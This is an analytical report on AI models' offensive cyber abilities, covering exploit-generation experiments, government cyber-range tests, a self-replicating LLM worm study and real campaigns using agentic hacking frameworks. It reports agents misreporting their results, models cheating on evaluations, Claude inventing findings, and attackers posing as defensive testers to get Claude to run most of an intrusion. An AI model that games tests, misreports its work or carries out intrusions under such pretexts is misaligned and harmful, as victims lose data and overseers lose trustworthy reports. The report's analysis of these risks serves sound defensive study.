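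OpenAI ran its largest experiment in mid-October, using a model built for security work that it released in November as GPT-6 Cyber. The experiment targeted the latest Linux kernel on a standard desktop system with its usual protections on. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026), AI agents listed 2,308 possible flaws within 12 hours. Other agents reproduced 1,724 of them in 30 hours. The last group wrote 1,169 exploits, from 948 distinct flaws, that give an ordinary user administrator control of the machine.

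The run cost $1,213,430, or $1,279 for each of the 948 exploited flaws. That excludes the pay of the researchers, who reviewed every exploit and patch before it went to Linux maintainers. Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* reports that 588 of the flaws were previously unknown. With the same system, GPT-5.6 Sol had exploited only 166 flaws, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026), so most of the improvement came from the model rather than the software around it.

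The agents' own reports were not fully reliable. Those from an early run listed 200 successful exploits, but reviewers found that 20 of these had reached administrator rights through a different flaw than the assigned one. That is a problem for someone who wants to fix a particular flaw, but not for an attacker, who gets administrator rights either way.

These were all local exploits. Mythos Preview had already produced exploits of this type on Linux in April, though far fewer. Remote exploits are more dangerous because they can give an attacker initial access to a system. GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks in OpenAI's test of remote attacks on business software such as GitLab and PostgreSQL. It failed only one task, which implies that the test had about 20.

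Anthropic's newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, is much stronger than the one from April. It rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published vulnerabilities, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). It also solved 341 of 869 tasks (39%) on ExploitGym, according to newsletter writer thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5% on that benchmark, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026). The best score has probably more than doubled in half a year, from Mythos Preview's 17% in May, though the comparison is rough because the task lists and settings differed.

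### Exploits from public records

Attackers don't always need the newest models. Academic researchers have been building agents that turn CVE entries, which are written descriptions of software flaws, into attacks. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes an early experiment by Kang and colleagues in which an agent based on GPT-4 exploited 87% of a small set of disclosed flaws, while GPT-3.5 exploited none.

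Later systems cover far more flaws. *A Dual-Loop Agent Framework for Automated Vulnerability Reproduction* (2026) describes a system in which one component reads the CVE description and proposes an attack, a second writes and runs it, and a third decides after a failure whether the plan or the code was at fault. In tests on 617 real vulnerabilities from two collections, it reproduced 82.9% of one collection and 54.3% of the other. Reproducing a flaw can mean as little as triggering it, so these results are closer to the crash level than to the hardened-system level. Some of these agents also need the source code. The system in *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (2025) does, so it would be of little use against closed software like Windows.

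Memorization can also distort these results. *AXE* (2026) criticizes an earlier evaluation for using a model trained after the flaws became public, since its training data may have included the exploits. This matters a lot for judging the model's ability to devise exploits, but less for judging the danger to a company with an unpatched server, because a memorized exploit works as well as a new one. The company needs to know how well models perform in the first days after disclosure, before there are exploits to memorize. The Windows test and OpenAI's set of 20 recent flaws are much better evidence for that.

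### Are attackers actually faster?

Mandiant, now part of Google, publishes the best-known figures on time to exploit. The average was 63 days in 2018, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. According to Positive Technologies' *M‑Trends 2026 report* (2026), Mandiant's M-Trends 2026 report put the estimated average at minus seven days, which means that attackers struck, on average, a week before the patch or public disclosure.

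The security company Rapid7 uses a different measure, which ends when CISA adds a flaw to its catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities. In Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report Infographic*, the median time fell from 8.5 to 5 days and the mean from 61 to 28.5 days. A few slow cases pull the mean well above the median. The measure includes the time CISA needs to learn of an attack and list the flaw, so part of the decline may come from CISA working faster. Rapid7 also counted 146 newly disclosed serious flaws with confirmed exploitation in 2025, up from 71 in 2024.

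AI exploit writing explains little of the drop from 63 days to minus seven. The drop came before Mythos Preview existed, since M-Trends 2026 covers investigations from January through December 2025, according to Mandiant. Cheng and colleagues write that the strongest models of February 2026 could barely develop exploits, even in simulations with most defenses disabled. That is too harsh, given the GPT-5.2 experiment. Models may well have helped human experts with parts of the work in 2025. In May of that year, a researcher used OpenAI's o3 model to find a new Linux flaw, according to Beebom's *OpenAI's o3 AI Found a Zero-Day Vulnerability in the Linux Kernel*. But o3 was unreliable. When the researcher tested it on another flaw he already knew about, it found the flaw in only 8 of 100 runs.

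The average is also a poor measure of speed, because zero-days distort it. Suppose attackers exploit ten flaws in a year, five of them 30 days before the patch and five 20 days after it. The average time to exploit is minus 5 days. The next year they exploit six before the patch and four after, with the same timing. The average falls to minus 10 days, although attackers are no faster at turning a patch into an exploit.

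Something like this probably happened. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* describes espionage groups that target routers and other network equipment, which usually lacks the monitoring software found on ordinary computers. A group that can hide in this equipment for months has good reason to use a zero-day on it, with or without AI.

The usual definition of time to exploit also leaves out the attackers AI should help most, those who start after a patch is released. In 2025, at least two groups exploited a pair of flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint as zero-days, and three more began after the patches came out in late July. Only the first two groups' attacks determined the time to exploit for those flaws. If an AI model had let the other three start a day after the patches instead of three weeks after, the statistic would not have changed. Measuring AI's effect on patch comparison would require tracking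 how long after a patch each new group begins to attack, excluding groups that already had the exploit.

Investigators can often date the first attack from a server's logs, but the logs don't record whether a person or an AI model wrote the exploit. The date alone therefore can't establish whether AI sped up the attack.

The figures for 2026 are stronger evidence of AI's effect, though more on the number of flaws than on the speed of attacks. Google's threat analysts reported in October that monthly vulnerability disclosures had more than doubled since the start of the year, and that the number of exploited vulnerabilities was on a similar path, according to ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel flaws*. Disclosures were already rising before then. An executive quoted in Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026)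 puts the increase at about 7.5-fold over ten years, mostly before AI played a role. That averages roughly 22% a year, so a doubling within ten months is a clear break from the longer trend.

AI is the most likely cause of that break, which coincides with the arrival of models that can find thousands of flaws. Defenders were using many of those models, however, and a flaw they disclose still becomes an N-day, a publicly known flaw that attackers can use against anyone who patches late. If disclosures and exploited flaws both doubled, attackers were exploiting about the same share of disclosed flaws as before, which they could do without getting any faster.

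### The forecasts of March 2026

Shortly before Mythos Preview appeared, three well-known security figures predicted two to three years of upheaval because AI was finding flaws faster than defenders could respond. Otto (2026) interviewed them in *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'*. They were Kevin Mandia, who founded Mandiant and now runs an AI security company; Alex Stamos, a former security chief at several large technology firms; and Morgan Adamski, a former executive director of US Cyber Command. Some of their predictions can be checked.

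They were right about discovery. Microsoft's monthly update in June contained a record number of fixes, and Krebs on Security's *A Record Breaking Patch Tuesday for June 2026* (2026) quotes an analyst who expects such volumes to become normal as models improve. Microsoft credited OpenAI's coding agent with reporting one of the flaws.

Stamos thought AI might generate sophisticated exploits on demand "six months or a year from now," which was too cautious. Anthropic published its Mythos Preview results eleven days after the interview appeared and had been collecting them for about a month, so the ability already existed when he made the prediction. But only some customers can get such exploits on demand. In OpenAI's test of remote attacks, GPT-6 Astra refused every task, and the company offers GPT-6 Cyber only to organizations it has approved.

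Stamos also said that AI might produce exploits on the level of EternalBlue within a year. The US National Security Agency developed EternalBlue, and after it leaked in 2017, attackers used it in WannaCry. The FreeBSD exploit is similar in that it takes over a machine remotely without a password. But EternalBlue did so much damage because it worked on Windows computers all over the world, and far fewer machines run a FreeBSD file server. That year ends in March 2027, and given what the autumn models can do, his prediction will more likely than not come true in a laboratory, if it hasn't already.

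Mandia's prediction of a "perfect storm for offense over the next year or two" is too vague to test. The rise in exploited vulnerabilities fits it, but most bad years for security would fit it too. His company also sells protection against such attacks, which is some reason to want figures, though not a reason to think he is wrong.

The most consequential forecast, still unresolved, is Stamos's warning that once Chinese open-source models catch up with American ones, "every 19-year-old in St. Petersburg" will have the abilities of an elite researcher. By June, Axios reported, some open-source models were finding flaws about as well as Mythos Preview. But finding flaws is easier than exploiting them. When Anthropic tested its Claude Opus 5 in July, the model had improved at finding flaws but was still far worse at exploiting them than Mythos 5, which the company had released only to a limited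 group. An open model could have the same weakness.

That gap matters less for N-days, because the patch already reveals the flaw. OpenAI expects that within a few years even less capable models may be able to write exploits for publicly known flaws, according to Cybernews' *OpenAI's agent uncovers 1K Linux kernel flaws, saving millions of dollars*. With an open model, no company could refuse the request or close the teenager's account. He would still have to get the exploit onto a victim's network and do something useful there.

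## How do AI agents carry out an intrusion, and what have tests shown?

An exploit usually gives an attacker one machine. To steal a company's data or hold it to ransom, the attacker still has to work out what else is on the network, find passwords, move to more valuable machines and copy the data out. On small, weakly defended test networks, AI agents can now do this work without human help. Fewer tests have had defenses in place, and the agents do worse in them.

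### The loop

A language model only produces text, so it can't break into anything by itself. An agentic offensive framework is software that connects the model to other programs. It gives the model the findings so far, the model picks the next step, and the framework runs the matching tool, usually one that security testers have used for years. The model reads the output, the framework records anything useful, and the loop starts again. ARTEX, Cairn and PentAGI are frameworks of this type, according to Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends*.

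Suppose the gang from the earlier example gives such an agent control of the hacked mail server. The agent scans the network and finds forty machines. The model identifies one as a likely backup server and finds an administrator's password in a file on the mail server. It tries the password on the backup server. If that works, the framework saves the result and the model searches the backup server for customer data. If not, the model tries something else. A human intruder would do much the same, but the agent doesn't need a person to enter the commands.

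*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes how small models fail when they don't keep good records. They repeat attacks that have already failed, lose track of passwords they found earlier, and try to gain administrator rights on machines they haven't entered yet. Guan and colleagues reduced these problems with a framework that splits the attack into stages, keeps notes, and makes the agent drop an approach that isn't working.

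An attacker with a mediocre model and a good framework may therefore do better than one would expect from the model's test scores. In OpenAI's Linux experiment, however, most of the improvement came from a better model. Both probably matter, with the framework likely helping most when the model is weak.

### Fewer pauses, more targets

People carrying out an intrusion spend much of their time reading output and deciding what to do next. Suppose, for illustration, that an intrusion takes 30 steps and the tool for each step runs for two minutes. A person who thinks for 15 minutes per step needs eight and a half hours, while a model that needs 30 seconds per step finishes in 75 minutes. A model ten times faster than that would save less than 14 more minutes, because the tools still take an hour. If the agent has to wait for an administrator to log in before it can steal a password, a faster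 model doesn't shorten the wait.

Real intrusions can be shorter than this. Help Net Security describes agents going from a first foothold to data theft in minutes, though current frameworks reach that speed by being less stealthy.

Agents also change how many intrusions one group can run. Bahrami, Chang and colleagues (2026) argue in *The End of the Gray Zone?* that human capacity has always limited cyber operations, including how fast a team finds targets and how many campaigns it can run at once. If each intrusion needs an operator's full attention, five operators can run five at a time. If an agent needs help for only five minutes an hour, each operator can supervise twelve, so the same team can run sixty. If agents need no help, the only limits are computing power and the supply of targets.

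AI agents could change who gets attacked. Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems, told Help Net Security that skilled attackers used to be scarce and therefore concentrated on valuable targets, while everyone else mostly faced crude automated scans. An agent can take the time to read a small company's old web pages and custom software closely. This seems right for the intrusion itself, but somebody still has to sell the stolen data or negotiate the ransom, and that work may become the new bottleneck.

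### Simulated corporate networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, builds simulated networks called cyber ranges. Its range "The Last Ones" simulates a corporate network with a built-in attack path of 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI includes weaknesses common in real companies, such as outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords. The AI agent starts with access to the network and a goal.

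AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete the whole chain. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and was the first model to finish the range. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16.

AISI has since tested a later version of Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, as reported in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Anthropic published the institute's results for Claude Opus 5 in July. The table also includes "Cooling Tower," a range with an industrial control system:

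| Model | Full completions of "The Last Ones" | Full completions of "Cooling Tower" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | None |
| Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 | None |
| Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | None |
| Claude Opus 5 | 8 of 10 | None |

Each model had only ten attempts, so the difference between six and eight completions could easily be chance, and AISI rates Opus 5 and the Mythos models as similarly capable on this range. But the change from Opus 4.6, which never finished, to Opus 5, which usually did, is too large to be luck.

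A patient attacker could probably do more than these numbers indicate. Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the 100-million-token limit, and AISI expects a higher limit would have helped. An incomplete attack can also do harm, because an intruder who gets stuck at step 22 may already have found something worth stealing.

The results for unfamiliar equipment are much harder to interpret. In April, Mythos Preview got stuck in the office part of the "Cooling Tower" range, so its failure doesn't show that it was bad at attacking industrial systems. The later version finished the range, but no other model has. Opus 5 reached at most three of the five goals, and AISI drew no strong conclusion about the model's ability to attack industrial equipment.

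AISI's published range results seem to stop with Opus 5, so they don't cover the stronger models of the autumn. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, reports that the model matched or beat Mythos 5 on the company's internal cyber tests, but the four capability tests it lists cover finding or exploiting flaws, not carrying out a whole intrusion. Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on short network attack simulations, and the model succeeded every time. GPT-5.6 Sol had already reached 94%, so these simulations have become too easy to distinguish between the best models.

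### How long a task can an agent finish?

AISI also measures models' "time horizons" on smaller, self-contained hacking tasks. A time horizon is the length of task a model can complete with a given reliability, where length is the time a human expert would need, not the time the model takes. For example, AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

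In November 2025, AISI estimated that time horizons were doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, which means time horizons grow nearly sixfold a year instead of nearly threefold. The newer estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out. METR, a research nonprofit, finds a similar pace in software engineering, with a doubling time of 4.2 months by AISI's calculation.

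Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did far better than either trend predicted. Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's longest tasks, which take an expert between 8 and 12 hours, on every attempt. GPT-5.5 completed five of them on every attempt. If time horizons had doubled every 4.7 months after Sonnet 4.5 came out in late September 2025, a model released in early April 2026 would have had a time horizon of around 40 minutes.

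AISI can no longer reliably estimate the upper limit of what such models can do, because it has no tasks longer than 12 hours. It also capped each attempt at 2.5 million tokens, a fortieth of the range budget, to keep the results comparable over time. Without the cap, the models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon.

The human data in the comparison are less reliable. AISI timed experts on a little over a third of its tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. It has only a few human timings for the six longest tasks, which matter most for the newest models.

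GPT-5.5 took 10 minutes and 22 seconds to solve a reverse-engineering task that might take a human expert about 12 hours, according to Digital Today. That is about 70 times faster, but it is only one task, and AISI warns that AI also struggles with some tasks that people do quickly. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on a broader set of expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. None of these tests compared an agent with a professional on the same network. But even an agent that is worse than the best professionals would be useful to a criminal gang if it were better than the people the gang could otherwise hire.

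Cheating may also have inflated these scores. In July, AISI reported that it had found models cheating in every one of its cyber capability evaluations. If a model finds a shortcut that would not exist on a real network and the graders miss it, its score is too high.

### The Toronto worm

A computer worm is malware that copies itself from machine to machine. WannaCry and other worms of its time carried a fixed set of attacks, so machines with the right patches were safe. In June 2026, Guan and colleagues, most of them at the University of Toronto, published a study of a worm that uses a language model to work out a separate attack for each machine.

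Guan and colleagues released the worm 15 times on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines, which included Linux and Windows computers and small connected devices. Each run lasted seven days without human help. On average, the worm correctly identified 31.3 vulnerabilities, gained administrator-level control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4. Its copies also copied themselves, for up to seven generations. The researchers write that the worm exploited 73.8% of the network, but 23.1 of 33 machines is 70%. The 73.8% seems to be the share of the 31.3 identified vulnerabilities that the worm exploited.

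The worm used an open-weight model from 2025, which anyone can download and run on their own hardware. The model fits on a single high-end graphics processor. When the worm took over a machine with such a processor, it ran the model there, and copies of the worm on weaker machines sent their requests to it. The worm therefore ran on its victims' computing power and didn't depend on any AI company.

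The worm also used published advisories to exploit three vulnerabilities that became public after the model's training ended. In earlier tests, models had similarly turned patches into exploits, but the worm's model was much weaker and did this in the middle of an attack. Defenders can't rely on one patch against such a worm, because it can look for a different flaw on the next machine.

The Toronto worm was slow, however. It spread to twenty machines in a week, while WannaCry hit hundreds of thousands of systems within days. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since the Toronto worm had only 33 machines to attack and few processors to run on. The network was also unusually easy to attack, because every machine had at least one planted vulnerability, none had active defense software, and nobody was trying to stop the worm.

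Guan and colleagues deliberately left out features that would have helped the worm hide. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) therefore treats the experiment as stronger evidence that a worm can adapt than that it can go unnoticed. Defenders could still stop its spread by patching, canceling stolen passwords, or dividing the network so that one part can't reach another. But they would have to do this quickly and in many places at once, because surviving copies can reinfect cleaned machines.

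The published study omits much of the framework's design and tools, and the university is setting up a process for vetted researchers to request access. This is sensible, but it makes it hard for outsiders to judge how much of the success came from the model and how much from expertise the researchers built into the framework.

In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, a separate study from May 2026, publicly available models also broke into machines and copied themselves. So the basic ability doesn't depend on one team's framework or on access to the strongest models.

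Open models are improving, too. In July, AISI found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, had about the same cyber abilities as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. If the smaller gap also held for Mythos Preview, an open model of similar ability would have been due between August and November 2026. But AISI cautions that its result doesn't predict whether open models will repeat Mythos Preview's jump in ability.

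### What happens when someone is watching?

The systems in AISI's ranges record suspicious activity, but nobody acts on it, and an agent isn't penalized for setting off an alarm. The networks are also small, and the agent doesn't have to choose a target or break into the network.

Even a modest risk of being caught at each step would add up over a long attack. If each of 32 steps has a 2% chance of setting off an alarm that ends the intrusion, the agent gets through undisturbed 52% of the time. At 5% per step, this falls to 19%, and at 10%, to about 3%. These percentages hold only if somebody responds before the next step, which is difficult when the agent takes a minute per step. Roth points out that an alert can arrive in seconds, but deciding to take an important system offline can still take an hour.

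AISI has started to add defenses to its test ranges. Its newer range, "Doing Life," resembles "The Last Ones" but runs antivirus software on every machine, disables older protocols, and requires digital signatures on network traffic to prevent tampering. As of July, no model had finished it. Opus 5 came closest, reaching step 22 of 23. Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview each reached step 21 but completed more steps on average than Opus 5.

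AISI treats this as further evidence that models can work their way through a small network with basic protections. That seems fair even without a full completion, since an attack that reaches the second-to-last step has got past most of the obstacles. But these protections are all passive, and there is still nobody responding to the intruder.

The scenarios in Irregular's CyScenarioBench are based on real incidents and include simulated employees, some more careful than others, and monitoring that responds to the attacker. Anthropic reported that, with safeguards switched off, Mythos 5 succeeded 47.0% of the time on nine of the challenges, compared with 33.7% for Opus 5. GPT-6 Astra later averaged 59% on a set of ten, up from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and solved nine of the ten at least once. Active monitoring therefore doesn't reliably stop these agents. But Irregular keeps the scenarios private,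 so outsiders can't tell how closely the simulated defense resembles a competent security team.

Astra was barely better than Sol at hiding, scoring 52% to Sol's 51% in Irregular's separate tests of evasion. Its much higher success rate in the long scenarios probably came from better planning and exploitation rather than greater stealth. This fits the description of today's frameworks as fast but noisy.

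Irregular also saw no successful attack by Astra on a fully hardened target. This appears to conflict with OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which rates the model at the company's "Critical" level of cyber ability. A model reaches that level if it can either develop working zero-day exploits for many hardened, critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out whole attacks on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI explains the rating in terms of finding and exploiting flaws, and its own experts saw Astra break into a hardened browser and operating system. The rating is therefore much better evidence that Astra can write exploits than that it can run a complete intrusion against a strong defense.

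Being caught matters more to an attacker that needs a specific target. A spy agency that wants files from one ministry may lose its only way in after a single alarm, while a ransomware gang that would accept almost any victim can try elsewhere. At Mythos Preview's April success rate of 30%, attempts on 1,000 networks as weak as "The Last Ones" would end in about 300 takeovers, if the gang could get into all of them first. But the other 700 attempts would leave traces, which defenders could share with companies the gang hadn't reached yet.

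## What have AI-run attacks on real targets shown?

By November 2026, several hacking groups had used AI agents to attack real organizations, some successfully. The agents mostly used familiar techniques but worked much faster than human intruders and on many networks at once. People still chose the targets and sometimes supplied the stolen keys that made an attack possible. The published cases are good evidence that such attacks happen, but much weaker evidence of how often they occur or succeed.

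### The Vapor Panda campaign

On October 29, 2026, shortly before the ONCD warning, the security company CrowdStrike published a report on a China-linked espionage group it calls Vapor Panda. The group began using ARTEX, one of the agentic offensive frameworks described earlier, on October 17, and over the next 11 days it targeted more than 200 organizations in at least 14 countries. The targets included foreign ministries, the offices of a European president and prime minister, telecom companies, and 19 US organizations in fields such as semiconductors, defense and nuclear energy.

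Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) describes how the group's main agent gave tasks to planner and worker agents, which recorded what they learned in a shared store. The agents ran mostly on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, plus a second commercial model that CrowdStrike couldn't identify. If one route into a network failed, the agents tried another. They could also try several at once, such as a company's website, cloud services and mail server, according to the passages of CrowdStrike's report in National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* (2026).

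At one pharmaceutical company, an agent combined two weaknesses. It presented a SAML assertion, a message from one system to another confirming that a user has logged in, without the digital signature that should prove the message is genuine. It also used an XXE flaw, which lets an attacker hide a request in a document so that the server reading the document fetches something on the attacker's behalf. The agent used these to reach an internal service that issues credentials to cloud servers, and then worked its way up to one of the company's most powerful administrator accounts. Both techniques were already known, but the agent found the two openings and worked out that they could be used together.

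Adam Meyers, who leads CrowdStrike's work on attackers, said that human intruders typically enter up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500. That is at least 37 times as many, but an agent can try things that an experienced person would rule out, so it probably doesn't make 37 times as much progress.

In one intrusion, the planning agents alone read about 1.4 billion tokens. AISI capped an entire attempt on its corporate test range at 100 million. Much of the difference may come from agents rereading the same notes.

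### Nine victims or 140?

Kapko's *China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool* (CyberScoop, 2026) reports that the group compromised about 140 of its targets. This figure is based on CrowdStrike's statement that it had either confirmed a compromise or had "moderate confidence" in one at about 70% of the targets. CrowdStrike's own report confirms what the attackers did after breaking in at only nine organizations, where they installed BloodAlchemy, a backdoor (a hidden program that lets an intruder return). CrowdStrike also saw them guessing passwords at a dozen or more others.

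Both numbers can be right. Investigators usually need data from a victim's own machines to confirm what an intruder did inside the network, and they are unlikely to get that from 200 organizations in two weeks. Nine is therefore a minimum, while 140 is an estimate that includes an unpublished number of uncertain cases. Some of the 140 may also be networks where the attackers had a foothold they hadn't yet used.

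If the attacks were evenly spaced, a seven-day defense cycle would have produced a detection after about 64% of the compromises. But the campaign was still active when CrowdStrike published its report, so the detection would have come in time for a larger share of the eventual victims.

WannaCry hit far more than 200 organizations without AI, but it used the same attack on all of them, while Vapor Panda's agents looked for a different way into each network. CrowdStrike hasn't published a comparable count for the group's earlier, manual campaigns, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

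### What the people did

CrowdStrike recovered transcripts in which a human operator instructed the agents in Chinese at decision points. The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026) reports that these messages were labeled "human instruction." They told the agents, for example, to extract administrators' passwords and to write web shells, which are scripts that let an attacker run commands on a web server.

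The operator's help mattered most in an attack on a Greek government organization. The operator gave the agent a 2022 copy of the organization's mail server directory, which contained authentication keys that the organization had probably never replaced. The agent used the keys to forge an administrator's login token and read people's mail. In one user's sent messages, it found settings for the organization's VPN, which lets staff connect from outside. It then got into the internal network using those settings and a VPN key that the operator said came from a 2024 email leak.

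The agent did most of the technical work, but it started with keys that someone had obtained years earlier. If the organization had replaced them, neither a human nor an AI could have used this route. According to Proto Thema's *Οι Κινέζοι χάκερ Vapor Panda πίσω από την κυνβερνοεπίθεση στο ΥΠΕΞ*, the head of Greece's cybersecurity authority has since confirmed that a known Chinese group attacked the foreign ministry. This is probably the same attack, but that is unconfirmed because CrowdStrike didn't name its Greek victim.

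CrowdStrike connects the campaign to Vapor Panda because it found a link between the group's infrastructure and the server that controlled the agents. The company has studied the group's servers, malware, web shells and choice of targets since 2021, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *China-linked hackers target Korean foreign policy organizations using AI tools*. The infrastructure link is important because the other clues are weak. Anyone could download ARTEX, and a Chinese-speaking criminal could have written the same instructions.

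This was the first time CrowdStrike had seen Vapor Panda use AI for intrusions. The group had previously spied mostly on governments, think tanks and energy companies, but now it also targeted drug makers, chip companies and the nuclear and defense sectors. AI may have let it take on more targets, though new orders from its sponsors could also explain the change.

### ARTEX spreads

A developer using the name Autumn-27 released the hacking tool ARTEX on GitHub in July 2026, saying it was for authorized security tests. The developer withdrew the code on October 8 after reports of abuse. By then, others had copied, translated and renamed it, and a commercial edition was available. The research company Censys found 1,465 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* (2026). About a tenth ran on machines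 that also hosted other tools common in cyberattacks. The rest could belong to criminals, legitimate testers or curious people.

Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026) summarizes a warning the FBI issued on November 13. Attackers had used ARTEX since at least August, in fields from banking to health care, and some intrusions had gone from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours. That timing seems to come from Microsoft's investigation of Storm-0940, another China-linked group. The FBI considers ARTEX especially good at finding neglected systems, such as supplier portals and old software. Its noisy activity may set off alarms, but defenders have little time to act on them.

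The FBI also found that most attackers ran ARTEX on Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's cheap "Flash" models. These had no visible safeguards if the attacker described the work as penetration testing.

Storm-0940 compromised ConnectWise Cloud Backup, a service that backs up other companies' data, and then targeted more than 2,250 of its customers' cloud accounts. Infosecurity Magazine writes that the compromise "enabled access" to those accounts, but IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks on Banks* (2026) notes that the warning's figure counts attempted sign-ins rather than confirmed breaches.

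CrowdStrike counted about 45 attacks by AI agents in September and 126 in October, before the month was over. More groups were almost certainly using agents, since several companies independently found new groups doing so. But the near-tripling may overstate the growth in attacks, because analysts had probably also become better at recognizing ARTEX's traces.

In late November Microsoft named more users of ARTEX, including North Korean groups and Salt Typhoon, a Chinese group known for breaking into American telecom companies. TechRadar's *Microsoft says Chinese and North Korean hacking groups are now actively using ARTEX* also mentions that unidentified attackers, apparently using ARTEX, stole data from three US intelligence agencies, including the CIA.

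Rohit Nambiar of Google's threat intelligence group sees no evidence so far of fully autonomous attacks, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*. But having a person involved may matter less to defenders than it sounds, because an operator who sends one instruction an hour no longer slows the attack down much.

### The 2025 espionage case

Anthropic had disclosed a similar campaign a year earlier. In September 2025 it noticed suspicious activity in Claude Code, its coding agent, and traced it to a Chinese state-sponsored group it labeled GTG-1002. Paul, Weiss' *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large Scale AI Orchestrated Cyberattack* (2025) summarizes the case. The attackers told Claude they worked for a cybersecurity firm and were running defensive tests. Claude then carried out 80 to 90% of the operation by itself, against about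 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Four of the intrusions succeeded, according to the security company ZeroFox.

The 80 to 90% figure shouldn't be taken too literally, because a person who picks the target and decides which data to steal makes very few of the decisions in an intrusion, but those decisions are among the most important. CrowdStrike published no such percentage for Vapor Panda, so we can't tell which campaign was more automated.

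Anthropic reported that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have credentials that didn't work. The attackers therefore had to check its results, which used up some of the time they had saved.

GTG-1002 succeeded against about 13% of its targets. Vapor Panda's success rate was between 4.5% and 70%, depending on whether one counts nine victims or 140, so the two cases don't show whether AI-run attacks became more successful. Vapor Panda did have more targets, and who could intervene also changed. Anthropic could ban the accounts it found GTG-1002 using, but Vapor Panda relied mostly on a DeepSeek model. The Korea JoongAng Daily reports that Vapor Panda may also have run models on its own machines, where no AI company could cut it off.

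### Criminals with agents

From late September to early October 2026, an attacker used ARTEX to steal customer data from South Korean financial companies. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (2026) names two victims, Shinhan Bank and Yegaram Savings Bank, which reported breaches affecting 25,000 and 40,000 people. The FBI puts the total at about 67,000. The attacker entered one bank through a service that brokers use to check on loan applications, and another through a system that supports employees' mobile work. The FBI warned about attackers getting in through secondary systems like these.

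The number of targets, the share of the work that AI did, and the model's errors are unknown in this case, but the attacker's mistakes are better documented. The attacker left folders containing whole sessions with the AI open on the internet, and in one session had typed a Telegram username and a location in China's Guangdong province. The attacker also asked Claude to help find Telegram groups that trade in Korean data, so selling stolen data evidently still took some work, even after AI had made it easier to steal.

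In another criminal campaign, ARTEX agents stole the keys that companies use to pay for AI models, and the attackers used them to pay for more searching. Amazon discovered this when the agents attacked its decoy systems with requests that contained records of their own operations, according to Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime*. The operators had told the agents which countries to search and in what order, and to grade each stolen key by what it could open. The records list hundreds of targets. Amazon couldn't verify the successes the agents reported on other people's systems, so the actual number is unknown.

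A third attacker, known as knaithe, had more trouble automating attacks. Deepwatch's *Active Exploitation, AI-Orchestrated Attacks, RCE, Session Hijacking* reports that an agent running on DeepSeek explored the targets and listed their weaknesses, but couldn't get past login barriers when it tried to break in by itself. Knaithe then used the agent's findings to attack by hand and stole data, so an agent can save an attacker a good deal of preparation even if it can't finish an intrusion.

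### What 832 banned accounts were doing

These cases are a small and unusual part of how attackers use AI. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) gives a broader view, analyzing 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers summarized each account's actions and matched them to ATT&CK, MITRE's catalog of attackers' tactics and techniques, which produced 13,873 observations.

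Most of these users wanted help preparing an attack. About 69% developed malware or other tools, while only 54 accounts (6.5%) used Claude for lateral movement, moving from one machine to others inside a victim's network. The data end four months before ARTEX appeared, so the share for lateral movement may well be higher now.

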